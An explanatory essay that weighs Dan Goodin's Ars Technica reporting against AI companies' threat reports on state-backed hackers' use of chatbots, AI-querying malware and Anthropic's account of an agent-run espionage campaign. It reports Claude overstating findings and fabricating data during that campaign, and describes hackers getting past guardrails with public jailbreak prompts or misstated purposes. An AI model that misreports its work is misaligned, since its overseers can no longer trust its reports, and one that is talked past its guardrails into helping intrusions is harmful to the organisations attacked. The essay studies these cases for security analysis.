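# Dan Goodin's reporting on state-backed hackers' use of AI chatbots

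## What the first company reports said about state-backed hackers, 2024 to early 2025

Dan Goodin is the security editor of Ars Technica, an American technology news site. He writes about software flaws, data breaches and espionage. An index of his articles from early 2025, *Dan Goodin*, includes pieces on two breaches at the software company Oracle, a phishing method that Russian spies were using successfully, and attacks in Ukraine through a flaw in the program 7-Zip. The *Dan Goodin* page of the American radio show Science Friday has two segments in which he explains security stories. In November 2025 he wrote two articles about hackers' use of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that produce text and computer code for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He concluded that the models were helping hackers with ordinary work but not making their attacks more dangerous.

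By then AI companies had been publishing reports on the subject for almost two years. Microsoft and OpenAI published a pair in February 2024, OpenAI published another that October, and Google published one in January 2025. The reports' conclusions were close to the one Goodin would later reach.

### How a threat report comes about

A threat report describes hostile activity that a company has seen on its own services or its customers' networks. The vendors that publish these reports sell AI models, security products or both. Investigations of state-backed groups (hacking teams that work for a government, or that analysts believe a government directs) often start with evidence from outside the chatbot. Microsoft tracks more than 300 hostile groups, 160 of them linked to states, through the online identities and servers they use. For the February 2024 reports, its analysts gave OpenAI what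 they had collected from such servers. OpenAI looked for signs of the same groups on its own platform and closed the accounts it found.

A vendor can see accounts and what their owners typed. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places that view in the middle of an operation, after the hackers have internet access and email addresses but before they have released any finished malware. The company can watch someone repair a faulty program, but it usually can't see whether the program later ran on a victim's computer.

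A company also cannot see what hackers do with other models. A group willing to try OpenAI's closely monitored service is probably also trying open-source models that are harder to watch, according to CyberScoop's *State-backed hackers are experimenting with OpenAI models*, so the February 2024 findings likely covered only part of the activity. OpenAI conceded something similar a year later, calling itself "one AI company among many" in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). Investigators also mostly begin with groups they already know, and all three of the hacking cases that OpenAI described in October 2024 began with a tip from outside. The record would therefore miss a careful team that nobody had identified, and it probably overrepresents careless and well-known groups.

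Companies that sell AI models also have a financial interest in making misuse look rare and contained, while those that sell defences benefit if the threat looks worth paying to stop. Microsoft had both interests in 2024, because it had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and its February post promoted its own product, Copilot for Security. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, quoted the security researcher Gary McGraw, who asked why companies did not build safer models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". Smaller vendors advertise more bluntly. ConnectWise's *The dark side* (2024), a post about criminals' use of AI, has an advertisement for the company's own detection service above the text.

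The findings may still be true. The reports describe specific requests by particular groups, and readers can judge these separately from the adjectives attached to them.

### Five groups, February 2024

Microsoft and OpenAI both published reports on the same five groups on 14 February 2024. Microsoft supplied most of the detail, while OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) has about a sentence on each group.

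Forest Blizzard, better known as Fancy Bear or APT28, belongs to Russian military intelligence. Its members asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to the war in Ukraine. They also sought help with basic scripts for tasks such as handling files and selecting data. Microsoft thought the group was exploring the uses of a new technology.

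The North Korean group Emerald Sleet, also called Kimsuky, spies on foreign experts on North Korea, often by posing as a university or a charity. It used the models to identify think tanks and specialists, and to draft text probably meant for spear-phishing, or emails written to fool a specific person. It also asked about publicly known software flaws, including "Follina", a weakness in a Microsoft support tool catalogued in 2022.

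Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, made the most openly hostile requests of the five. It had the models write phishing emails, including one made to look like it came from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. The group also got help with code for apps and websites, and tried to learn how to disable antivirus software and avoid detection in other ways on a machine it had broken into.

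Two of the groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon, whose targets are mainly in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal, researched companies and security tools, debugged code, and produced translations and messages that it could use to deceive people. It also asked about commands for gaining deeper control of a system after a break-in. Salmon Typhoon had previously targeted American defence contractors, but in 2023 it used the models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable individuals and regional politics. It also used them to translate technical papers, find errors in its code, and research common ways to hide a running program. When it asked for code that appeared malicious, the model refused.

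Microsoft concluded that attackers were using AI as "another productivity tool on the offensive landscape". Neither company had yet seen hackers use AI to develop a particularly novel technique, or found a significant attack that employed the models they monitored. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for such work beyond what people could already do with public tools that contained no AI. It had reached the same view earlier, in tests with outside security experts. Together, the hackers' requests and the test results are stronger evidence for the February finding than the hackers' accounts alone, though the finding covers only the models of 2023.

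### Faster work and new capability

All these verdicts depend on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the tools available before. Suppose an engineer in Lyon needs to read a pump manual in Japanese. She could work through it in a week with a dictionary or hire a translator, but with an LLM she gets a usable translation in minutes. This uplift is routine productivity, because it makes a known task faster or easier. The LLM would give her a new capability if it used the manual to find a dangerous fault in the pump that no engineer knew about and that she had no means of finding.

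Salmon Typhoon's use of chatbots for technical papers is similar to the pump manual example, except that the reader has worse intentions. The scripts, explanations of published flaws and phishing drafts belong in the same category, since hackers produced all of these before chatbots existed.

But if the engineer has no free week and no money for a translator, she doesn't read the manual, so for her the cheap translation is close to a new ability. The same goes for a hacker who codes badly. OpenAI's comparison with public tools tests whether something is possible at all, without considering how many people can do it or how often.

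It is also hard to tell from a prompt whether the user is acting legally. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) placed a meaningful share of hostile activity in a "gray zone" of requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as translating text, changing code or building a website. Such requests give a model's guardrails, the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests, little basis for refusing.

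### OpenAI's "more than 20" operations, October 2024

In October 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted more than 20 operations since the start of the year. Goodin later cited this report at second hand. The number includes hacking groups, but also covert influence campaigns, spam networks and other deceptive activity. Of the eleven case studies OpenAI chose to publish, three were about hacking. Another was about a hoax in which an account on X posted a fake error message that made the account look like a Russian troll whose credits for OpenAI's model had run out.

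Tom's Hardware's *Chinese and Iranian hackers use ChatGPT and LLM tools to create malware* misreported the figure as more than twenty cyberattacks, "all created via ChatGPT", which OpenAI had not claimed.

The three hacking cases are more informative than the total:

- SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, sent OpenAI's own employees emails with a malicious attachment, which the company's security systems blocked. Its ChatGPT accounts had asked how to find servers with a well-known flaw called Log4Shell, what themes would interest government staff, and which attachment names would get past filters.
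- CyberAv3ngers, which public reporting ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacks the industrial controllers that run water and power systems. It asked for the default passwords of such devices and for lists of electricity companies in Jordan. OpenAI remarked that an attacker would once have used a search engine for much of this.
- STORM-0817, also Iranian, got help with debugging malware for Android phones that could copy contacts, call logs, screenshots and the phone's location. It was also building a tool to collect details of Instagram users' followers, and one of the people it apparently tested this on was an Iranian journalist critical of the government.

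The STORM-0817 case is hard to square with the claim that hackers used the models only for office work, because this state-linked group was building spyware with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI said that the malware was "relatively rudimentary" and that the group could have got the same help from public tools. It also said it had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in hackers' ability to create substantially new malware. By the pump-manual test that is right, because programmers debug code without AI every day, but an attack made with routine help can still do serious harm.

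### Google on the misuse of Gemini, January 2025

Google had the widest sample. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers and reports on misuse of Gemini, matched known state-backed groups to Gemini accounts and reviewed their prompts, partly by hand and partly with an LLM. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, and it covered four of those countries in detail.

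| Country | Groups using Gemini | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | more than 10 | phishing text, research on defence experts and organisations, published software flaws, translation |
| China | more than 20 | scripts, troubleshooting, ways to get deeper into a network after a break-in |
| North Korea | 9 | research on targets and free web hosting, help with malicious code, job applications |
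| Russia | 3 | rewriting public malware in another programming language, adding encryption to code |

The Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30 per cent of their activity. It worked on phishing campaigns and asked for a list of critical software flaws from 2023. Google compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to save time. One of them asked how to install an Outlook plug-in silently on every computer in an organisation. North Koreans asked about average salaries and had Gemini write cover letters. Google linked this to the country's scheme to place IT workers in Western companies under false identities and send their wages to the regime.

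Russia's small share at Google is hard to interpret, and it isn't evidence that Russian hackers made little use of AI. Google suggested that they might be avoiding Western services for fear of surveillance, running models on their own machines, or using some other Western chatbot. At least one Russian group, Forest Blizzard, had been willing to use a Western service, OpenAI's, a year earlier.

Hackers' attempts to get around Gemini's guardrails were crude. They pasted in "jailbreak" prompts that anyone could find online, added a line asking for malware, and gave up when the model refused. In one session Gemini wrote Python code to convert data between formats, then refused to write the same code in a different scripting language. That refusal can hardly have hindered the hacker much, and it shows that the guardrails did not closely match how dangerous a request was.

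Google concluded that AI was useful to attackers but "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be", because it let them work faster and in greater volume without giving them novel capabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025), published the same day, 29 January, observed that this was milder than some of the headlines. Google also likened the value of LLMs for skilled hackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two ready-made toolkits for breaking into networks. That comparison is more worrying than Google's overall conclusion, since these toolkits save experts a great deal of labour even though they don't give them new abilities.

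The companies also left open why AI had helped the hackers so little. OpenAI mostly pointed to the limits of its models. Google partly credited Gemini's guardrails, which it said had withheld content that would have made the hackers more capable. If the models were too weak, the companies' conclusion that AI had helped little would hold only until better models arrived. But if the guardrails were the reason, an equally able model without them might already have been giving hackers more help, on machines no vendor could monitor.

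Google expected hackers' use of AI to change as they adopted new models and AI agents, which are LLMs that can use software tools to carry out a series of steps with little human direction. In November 2025 Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, wrote that attackers had begun to use AI for more than productivity gains and were trying out AI-enabled malware in live operations.

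## Google's malware findings and Goodin's reading of them, November 2025

Joyce's post accompanied a longer report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published the same day, 5 November 2025. The report was less cautious than her post. It opened with the claim that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations".

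The main news was malware that contacts an LLM while running on a victim's computer. Ordinary malware carries its own instructions, so an antivirus company that has studied one copy can usually recognise the next. The new programs instead carry requests in plain English, send them to a model and run whatever code comes back. In principle that code can differ on every machine, which would make it harder to recognise.

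### The five samples

Google listed five programs in which it saw a new use of AI.

| Sample | Purpose | Found in real use? | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitShell | remote control of a computer after a break-in | yes | Google named no group; the code is public |
| PromptFlux | installing itself and rewriting its own code to avoid antivirus software | no, still in development | unknown, though the file names suggest criminals after money |
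| PromptSteal | copying documents and system details | yes, against Ukraine | APT28, the Russian military intelligence group |
| QuietVault | stealing software developers' access keys | yes | Google named no group |
| PromptLock | ransomware, which locks or steals files for a ransom | no, a proof of concept | researchers at New York University |

Google's opening claim rests mostly on PromptSteal and QuietVault, the only two of the five malware samples that both used a model and were found in real attacks. As Google described it, FruitShell contains text meant to mislead security tools that use a model, but doesn't use one itself.

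PromptSteal was the first malware that Google had seen querying an LLM in a live operation. Ukraine's government had described it in July under the name LAMEHUG. According to CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the country's computer emergency team, the attackers sent it to executive bodies in emails that seemed to come from a ministry official. CERT-UA had only moderate confidence that APT28 was responsible, while Google named the group without qualification. Because the program got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open Chinese model, through the hosting site Hugging Face, Google couldn't cut off its access to the model by closing Gemini accounts.

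### What state-backed groups did with Gemini

The report's findings on Gemini users were closer to what Google had written in January. Groups from China, Iran and North Korea were still using the chatbot at every stage of their operations, from researching targets to stealing data. At least one user got past the guardrails by misstating the purpose of a request.

Some groups were using Gemini to attempt work that was new to them. The Iranian group MuddyWater had relied on public tools and was now developing its own malware. It gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. A suspected Chinese group wanted help with cloud systems it didn't know well. APT42, the Iranian group described in the January report as a heavy Gemini user, tried to build a tool that could answer questions about a collection of personal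 data, such as who owned a phone number or where somebody had travelled.

The North Korean group UNC1069, which steals cryptocurrency, used Gemini to write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. The group also tried to get code from it for the thefts.

In its comments on several of these cases, Google Threat Intelligence Group repeated that hackers were using Gemini for productivity and not for novel capabilities. Those comments concern what the groups typed into Gemini, while the report's first sentence concerns a handful of malware programs, which explains the apparent contradiction between them. MuddyWater's case falls between the two. Custom malware is not new, but Google called MuddyWater's "an evolution in the group's capability", so Gemini may have given this group more than a routine productivity gain.

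### Goodin's article

Goodin responded the same day in Ars Technica with *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025). He judged all five samples far below the standard of professional malware. Even simple defences that look for known features of a file could catch them, and the samples used methods that had appeared in earlier malware. He also wrote that they had no operational impact, by which he meant that defenders needed nothing new to stop them.

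Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, told Goodin that threats of this kind were developing very slowly after three years of generative AI, and that anyone who had paid for such malware should want a refund. A second outside source, a malware expert who asked not to be named, thought AI was helping malware authors do their jobs without making the results any scarier. That view is close to Microsoft's "productivity tool" verdict of 2024. The expert expected AI to get better but would not guess when or by how much.

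Goodin's larger target was publicity. He argued that AI companies, many of them looking for investment, were exaggerating when they presented AI-generated malware as widespread and as a present danger to ordinary defences. He gave Anthropic as a typical example, and added two security companies:

- ConnectWise had written that generative AI was making it easier for newcomers to become attackers. Its post also cited OpenAI's "more than 20" operations, and Goodin passed the figure on as 20 groups using ChatGPT to develop malware. OpenAI's total had included influence campaigns and spam.
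- Bugcrowd, which pays freelance hackers to find flaws in its clients' software, had reported that 74 per cent of hackers thought AI had made hacking more accessible. Goodin pointed out that the people in the survey had selected themselves.

Goodin accepted that vendors sometimes admit the limits of their findings, but complained that they rarely do so prominently. Google's report supports his complaint. Google announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse" in the first paragraph, but disclosed only further down that PromptFlux could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. It put PromptLock under a heading about "threat actors", with no mention of the university that made it.

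The motive Goodin attributed to the companies is harder to establish. A company that sells a model may gain if the public thinks the model is powerful, but it can also lose customers if they think the model helps criminals. Google was not looking for venture capital, and Bugcrowd and ConnectWise sell security services. In any case, a vendor's motive is a reason to check its evidence, and Goodin did not check Anthropic's.

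### Anthropic's ransomware case

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a threat report on the misuse of Claude. Goodin quoted its account of a criminal who used the model to develop and sell several kinds of ransomware. According to the full report, the seller was based in Britain, had been active on criminal forums since at least January, and charged $400 to $1,200. Anthropic believed the seller could not have written or fixed the main components without Claude.

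Goodin's experts and Anthropic addressed different questions, and their claims can both be true. The experts doubted that AI made malware more dangerous than what skilled programmers already write, while Anthropic said that someone without those skills could now produce malware and sell it.

Anthropic's evidence had gaps too. The company described the ransomware as capable, but named no victim and didn't report that any buyer had used it successfully. There is also some evidence against Anthropic's view of what beginners can do. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins tried to get malware out of AI models while acting as someone with no prior knowledge. In *AI malware*, a post by the security company Expel, he reported that such a person tends to get malware "that just doesn't work".

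The ransomware seller was also one of the less harmful cases in the August report. Goodin left out a criminal who used Claude in a data-theft campaign against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. He also left out a case closer to state-backed hacking. Anthropic described a nine-month campaign against Vietnam by a hacker whose methods and targets resembled those of Chinese state-backed groups. The hacker used Claude in almost every phase and appeared to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic did not describe a new kind of attack, so Goodin's experts could have kept their view, but the case is evidence that serious intrusions can involve routine help from AI.

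### Did the malware fail to work?

The headline is accurate for PromptFlux. Google found unfinished features in the malware. Tony Gee, a specialist quoted by Assured Intelligence (2025), concluded that it failed because Gemini lacks the information needed to evade antivirus software.

It is wrong about PromptSteal, at least as a general statement. APT28 used the program against Ukrainian targets, and Google saw newer versions that communicated differently and had code that was harder to read. The group probably would not have kept developing a tool that did nothing. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, still treats it as real malware and calls it the first known to build an LLM directly into an attack. However, neither Google nor CERT-UA reported how many documents the Russians obtained, so the public evidence shows that the program was used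 but not whether it succeeded.

ESET (2025), a security company, announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Two days later, the company learned that it was a university prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The episode fits Goodin's complaint about hype well, but it doesn't support the claim that the program failed. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues built PromptLock to test whether a model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish without a human operator (*Ransomware 3.0*, 2025). On a simulated company server, the model identified nine of the ten sensitive files, and the program encrypted all nine.

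Goodin quoted the researchers' list of limitations: the prototype could not persist in a system, spread to other computers or use advanced methods of hiding. Raz and colleagues had excluded these abilities from the start. They had also assumed that the program was already on the victim's machine, though getting it there is a large part of a real attacker's work. Their result is therefore weak evidence of a threat to actual companies, but they did not report a failure.

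QuietVault did serious damage, which readers of an article reporting no operational impact could easily miss. In August 2025 someone put malicious code of this kind into Nx, a set of tools that many programmers use. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz, counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked onto public pages, and over 2,000 verified passwords and keys. The attackers then used stolen keys to expose more than 6,700 private code collections. In 2026 Google described a case in which hackers began with QuietVault and gained full control of a victim's Amazon cloud account in less than 72 hours.

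The AI part of QuietVault performed poorly, however. Wiz found that it stole data in under a quarter of cases. Some victims had no AI tool for the malware to use, some tools refused the request, and others searched the wrong folder. The 20,000 files stolen through AI tools contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. Most of the damage came from conventional code, so Goodin had good reason to be unimpressed by the AI. He may also be right that defenders needed nothing new.

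The headline also called the samples "easily detected", which needs some qualification. Martin Kraemer of the security-training company KnowBe4 told Assured Intelligence that the two samples he discussed would have little or no effect on defenders. According to figures given with his comment, more than a third of leading scanners recognised PromptLock and more than half recognised QuietVault. A company using one of the other scanners would have needed some further defence. Scanners also get better at recognising a file once researchers have published it, so these results don't show how many would have recognised the samples on the first day of an attack.

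### Written by AI, or using AI

Goodin's headline calls the five families "AI-developed", and he treated them as a test of how well AI writes malware. Google had not reported that AI wrote any of them. Its findings were about programs that use a model while they run, whoever wrote them. Such a program could demonstrate a method that better programmers later adopt, even if it is badly written itself. An LLM could also write good malware that contains no AI.

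CivAI, a non-profit, made this distinction in *Google found real examples of AI-powered malware*, posted the day the report came out, and treated such malware as a real advance on using AI to write viruses. Hutchins was less impressed. He told Expel that malware authors were rewriting their code automatically long before LLMs, with tools that work very well and are sold in criminal markets, and he saw no reason for them to switch to a worse version because it used AI. His argument is a good one about PromptFlux but weaker against PromptSteal and PromptLock, in which the model supplied the program's commands, although a programmer could have written most of those in advance.

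Other specialists shared Goodin's low opinion. Uren and The Grugq (2025) discussed Google's findings five days later on the security podcast *Between Two Nerds*, in an episode titled "Why AI in malware is lame".

Goodin made a plainer mistake with one of his quotations. He wrote that Google had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" when it examined how hackers used AI to write code for controlling and disguising malware. But Google's sentence begins "For observed IO campaigns", meaning information operations, or covert propaganda, and it closes a short section on that subject. The preceding section covers the Chinese group APT41 and its code, which may explain the confusion. Google's repeated remark about productivity would have supported his point better, because it did refer to hacking groups.

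### Unit 42's count of 2026

Nobody had yet measured how much AI-enabled malware was reaching ordinary companies. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team at the American security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and found twelve of them in records from customers' computers. The company's products had detected and blocked all twelve, and none had required a new method of detection.

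Most of the other samples were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI-themed name. Seven of the twelve, or eight by the list of files at the end of the report, were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe an LLM helped to write. The most widespread of the twelve was a fake recipe application, which appeared at more than 50 organisations. Another was included only because it arrived alongside lures that used AI branding.

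These results agree with Goodin's two main points, about detection and the need for new defences. Unit 42 did find a gain in speed, since FunkSec's makers produced seven versions in six days. SecurityWeek headlined its article on the study *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, but Unit 42 had not compared success rates. It did not say how many of 405 conventional samples would have reached the same customers, so it is hard to know whether twelve is low.

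Palo Alto Networks was also assessing its own product, which its report advertised at the beginning and end. The company could count only files that someone had already linked to AI, and only on its customers' machines. It searched for those files by their digital fingerprints, which change whenever a file changes, so it would tend to miss a program that actually kept rewriting itself. The records from customers' machines ran from December 2024 to June 2025, ending in the month Google first saw APT28 using PromptSteal and two months before the attack on Nx.

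## Anthropic's account of a Chinese espionage campaign and Goodin's doubts, November 2025

On 13 November 2025, eight days after Google's malware report, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. The next day Goodin published *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*. He had written the week before about malware that he thought barely worked, but this time the hackers had broken into real organisations, and he had to argue that AI had added little to their success.

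### The campaign as Anthropic described it

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September and spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts and warning the organisations affected. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" but gave no exact number.

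The hackers used Claude as an AI agent. They built a software framework that handed out tasks to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and connected them to ordinary security-testing programs. Claude surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses, and after a break-in sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Human operators chose the targets and approved the move from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. According to Anthropic's shorter online summary, they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

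Anthropic also admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic first wrote in its summary that the attack made thousands of requests per second, which overstated its speed by hundreds of times. On 14 November, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

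### What "80 to 90 per cent" measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and Goodin's headline used the upper figure. The company never defined the unit of work, and it is hard to see how anyone would count a thousand automatic scans and one decision about which ministry to attack on the same scale. The full report applies the percentage to tactical work, while the summary applies it to the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, applied it to the campaign's tasks in sworn testimony in December 2025, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

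The estimate also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. He called the case the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but said it was not fully automatic. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90 per cent figure hard to accept and thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

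Goodin was therefore right to question the figure as a measure of autonomy. For uplift, however, the amount of labour the hackers saved matters more. Klein and Graham both thought the work would otherwise have taken about ten people, though Graham called this a preliminary estimate. Automating 90 per cent of the work would also mean one person could do the work of ten (80 per cent would imply five), so the two figures may be the same estimate expressed in two ways.

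### Would hackers get more from AI than other users do?

Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Goodin that he refused to believe attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time while everyone else had to deal with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeated his remarks.

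Tentler misread the number. Anthropic was estimating Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. Anthropic had also reported the same kind of unreliable output he complained about.

His broader argument, which doesn't depend on the number, is that security researchers have access to the same models as hackers but report useful, modest gains. For example, heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Bob Rudis wrote that he and others used AI to sort alerts, analyse logs and take programs apart to see how they work. If people who work with these tools every day can't automate an intrusion, it is reasonable to ask how GTG-1002 did it.

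An experiment published the following month suggests an answer. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Two existing agent programs, Codex and CyAgent, scored below most of the professionals. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS, a framework the researchers built themselves, outscored nine of the ten. The framework mattered even with the same model. Using GPT-5, ARTEMIS outscored five of the professionals and Codex outscored two.

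The software around a model can therefore make a large difference, and a group that invests in it may get results that ordinary users do not. This fits Klein's remark about where the human effort went, but it doesn't prove that GTG-1002's framework was any good. ARTEMIS had an easier job than a spy, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and the agents did not have to hide. It also made more mistakes than people did. Of the better version's findings, 18 per cent were invalid, as were 45 per cent of the other's, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings.

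### The low success rate

Goodin's article also emphasised how few attacks had worked. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a newsletter article, summarised the doubts, including the argument that a few successes among dozens of attempts hardly suggest a dangerous new capability.

But a low success rate does not show low uplift, because it leaves out effort. Suppose a team has 100 days of labour and needs 10 days for each target. It attacks 10 targets and breaches 30 per cent of them, for 3 breaches. Now suppose an AI agent does 90 per cent of the work, so that each target needs only 1 day of the team's labour. The team can attack 100 targets. Even if the success rate drops to 10 per cent, it gets 10 breaches, more than three times as many as before.

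The result depends on the assumptions, as some variations show:

| Hypothetical case | Human days per target | Targets attacked | Success rate | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| 90% of labour automated | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 80% automated | 2 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| 90% automated, after 50 days spent building the framework | 1 | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| 90% automated, plus 3 days per target checking the AI's claims | 4 | 25 | 10% | 2.5 |

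In the last case the team would have done better without AI, so Claude's fabrications are a more serious objection to Anthropic's account than the number of failed attacks. With 100 targets, the team would also be worse off than before if its success rate fell below 3 per cent.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models the financial damage AI might add to cyberattacks, includes a similar effect. It assumes that AI draws less skilled people into the hardest kinds of intrusion, where most of them fail, so the added attempts succeed less often than those of established attackers. For national-scale attacks, it assumes that only one AI-enabled attempt in a thousand succeeds, and the added harm rounds to zero. For easier attacks, it assumes that AI raises both the number of attempts and the success rate. These are modelling assumptions, not evidence of what hackers have done.

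GTG-1002's success rate may not have been low. If "a handful" means three to six, the group breached 10 to 20 per cent of its targets. Microsoft's head of digital security once gave about the same range for state hacking in general, according to TechHQ's *Microsoft: More than half of state-backed hacks are by Russia*. Other figures from before chatbots are higher. Microsoft's *Russian cyberattacks pose greater risk to governments and other insights* (2021) put the success rate of Russian state groups at 32 per cent, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. Fortune (2021) reported 44 per cent for Chinese groups from the same research. Microsoft was counting attacks it had detected, against different targets, so none of these numbers is a proper baseline for Anthropic's case.

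Better data could settle the matter. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide the risk from an attack into four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. Goodin's argument concerns only the third. For GTG-1002, an investigator would need to know:

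- how many hours people spent on the campaign, including building the framework and checking Claude's results;
- how many similar targets the same people could attack in that time without AI, and how many they would breach;
- what they stole, and how valuable it was compared with what they usually got;
- how much the group lost when Anthropic discovered it.

Anthropic can see part of this in its logs, but not the hours the hackers worked without Claude or their earlier record. Its ten-person estimate substitutes for that missing baseline. Murray and colleagues also had to rely on estimates, from human experts and from LLMs playing experts, and they advised against using their exact numbers for decisions. In their models, none of the four factors stood out as the main source of uplift.

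### Old tools

Kevin Beaumont, who had also been a source for Goodin on malware, objected that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". They had relied on freely available tools that defenders already know how to detect.

Anthropic agreed with most of this. Its report describes a toolkit of standard programs, and Graham, testifying for Anthropic, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Goodin and Beaumont therefore had the stronger argument on whether the campaign showed new capability.

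But existing defences don't help an organisation that hasn't installed them or that reacts too slowly. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, told TechRadar that the AI agent had replaced the person who would normally operate the tools. He said defenders had nothing new to defend against, but much less time to respond. Michael Coates, a security investor and former Twitter executive, told the House committee that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, while attackers could exploit well-known flaws on a large scale in a median of five days.

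Daniel Card, a security professional and one of the sceptics, complained in The Stack that most organisations can't patch even the servers they know about, and that attackers still wreck them with simple scripts. He meant that worrying about AI was a distraction. But if simple scripts are enough, hackers don't need new techniques to benefit from faster automation.

### The comparison with Metasploit

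Like Google in January, Goodin compared AI to the hacking toolkit Metasploit. He argued that Metasploit was useful but did not make attacks much more severe.

Metasploit lets a user combine ready-made code for exploiting a flaw with code to run after the break-in, which is far easier than writing both by hand. In 2011 Joshua Corman proposed "HD Moore's Law", named after Metasploit's creator, which holds that the power of casual attackers grows at the rate of Metasploit. *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013) explained that volunteers sometimes added a newly published flaw to the toolkit within hours. According to TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, many people argued that Metasploit had reduced the skill needed for a successful attack.

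Neither Corman nor Goodin offered a measurement. Corman was thinking of casual attackers, who gained most from ready-made code, while Goodin was thinking of how severe attacks became. Goodin may be right about severity, because experts could already write their own code. Corman's law has little direct bearing on GTG-1002, which Anthropic described as a well-resourced professional group. It applies better to Anthropic's warning that less experienced groups could now attempt something similar.

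The comparison is also inexact because Metasploit needs someone to run it and decide what to do next. In this campaign, Claude ran tools of that general kind and made many of the smaller decisions. It was more like a junior employee who knows how to use Metasploit, though it sometimes made up results.

### Missing technical evidence

Other critics doubted that anyone outside Anthropic could check the story. Threat reports usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the digital fingerprints of their files, which other organisations can look for on their own networks. Anthropic published none, and it named neither the victims nor the tools. heise online quoted Card calling the affair "a marketing stunt", and a security consultant summed up the report in The Stack as "90% Flex 10% Value".

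Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. This may have helped those organisations, but it did not help the public check the claims. MITRE's public catalogue of hacking methods now has an entry for the campaign, but every technique in it is attributed to the same source, so the entry does not independently confirm the claims.

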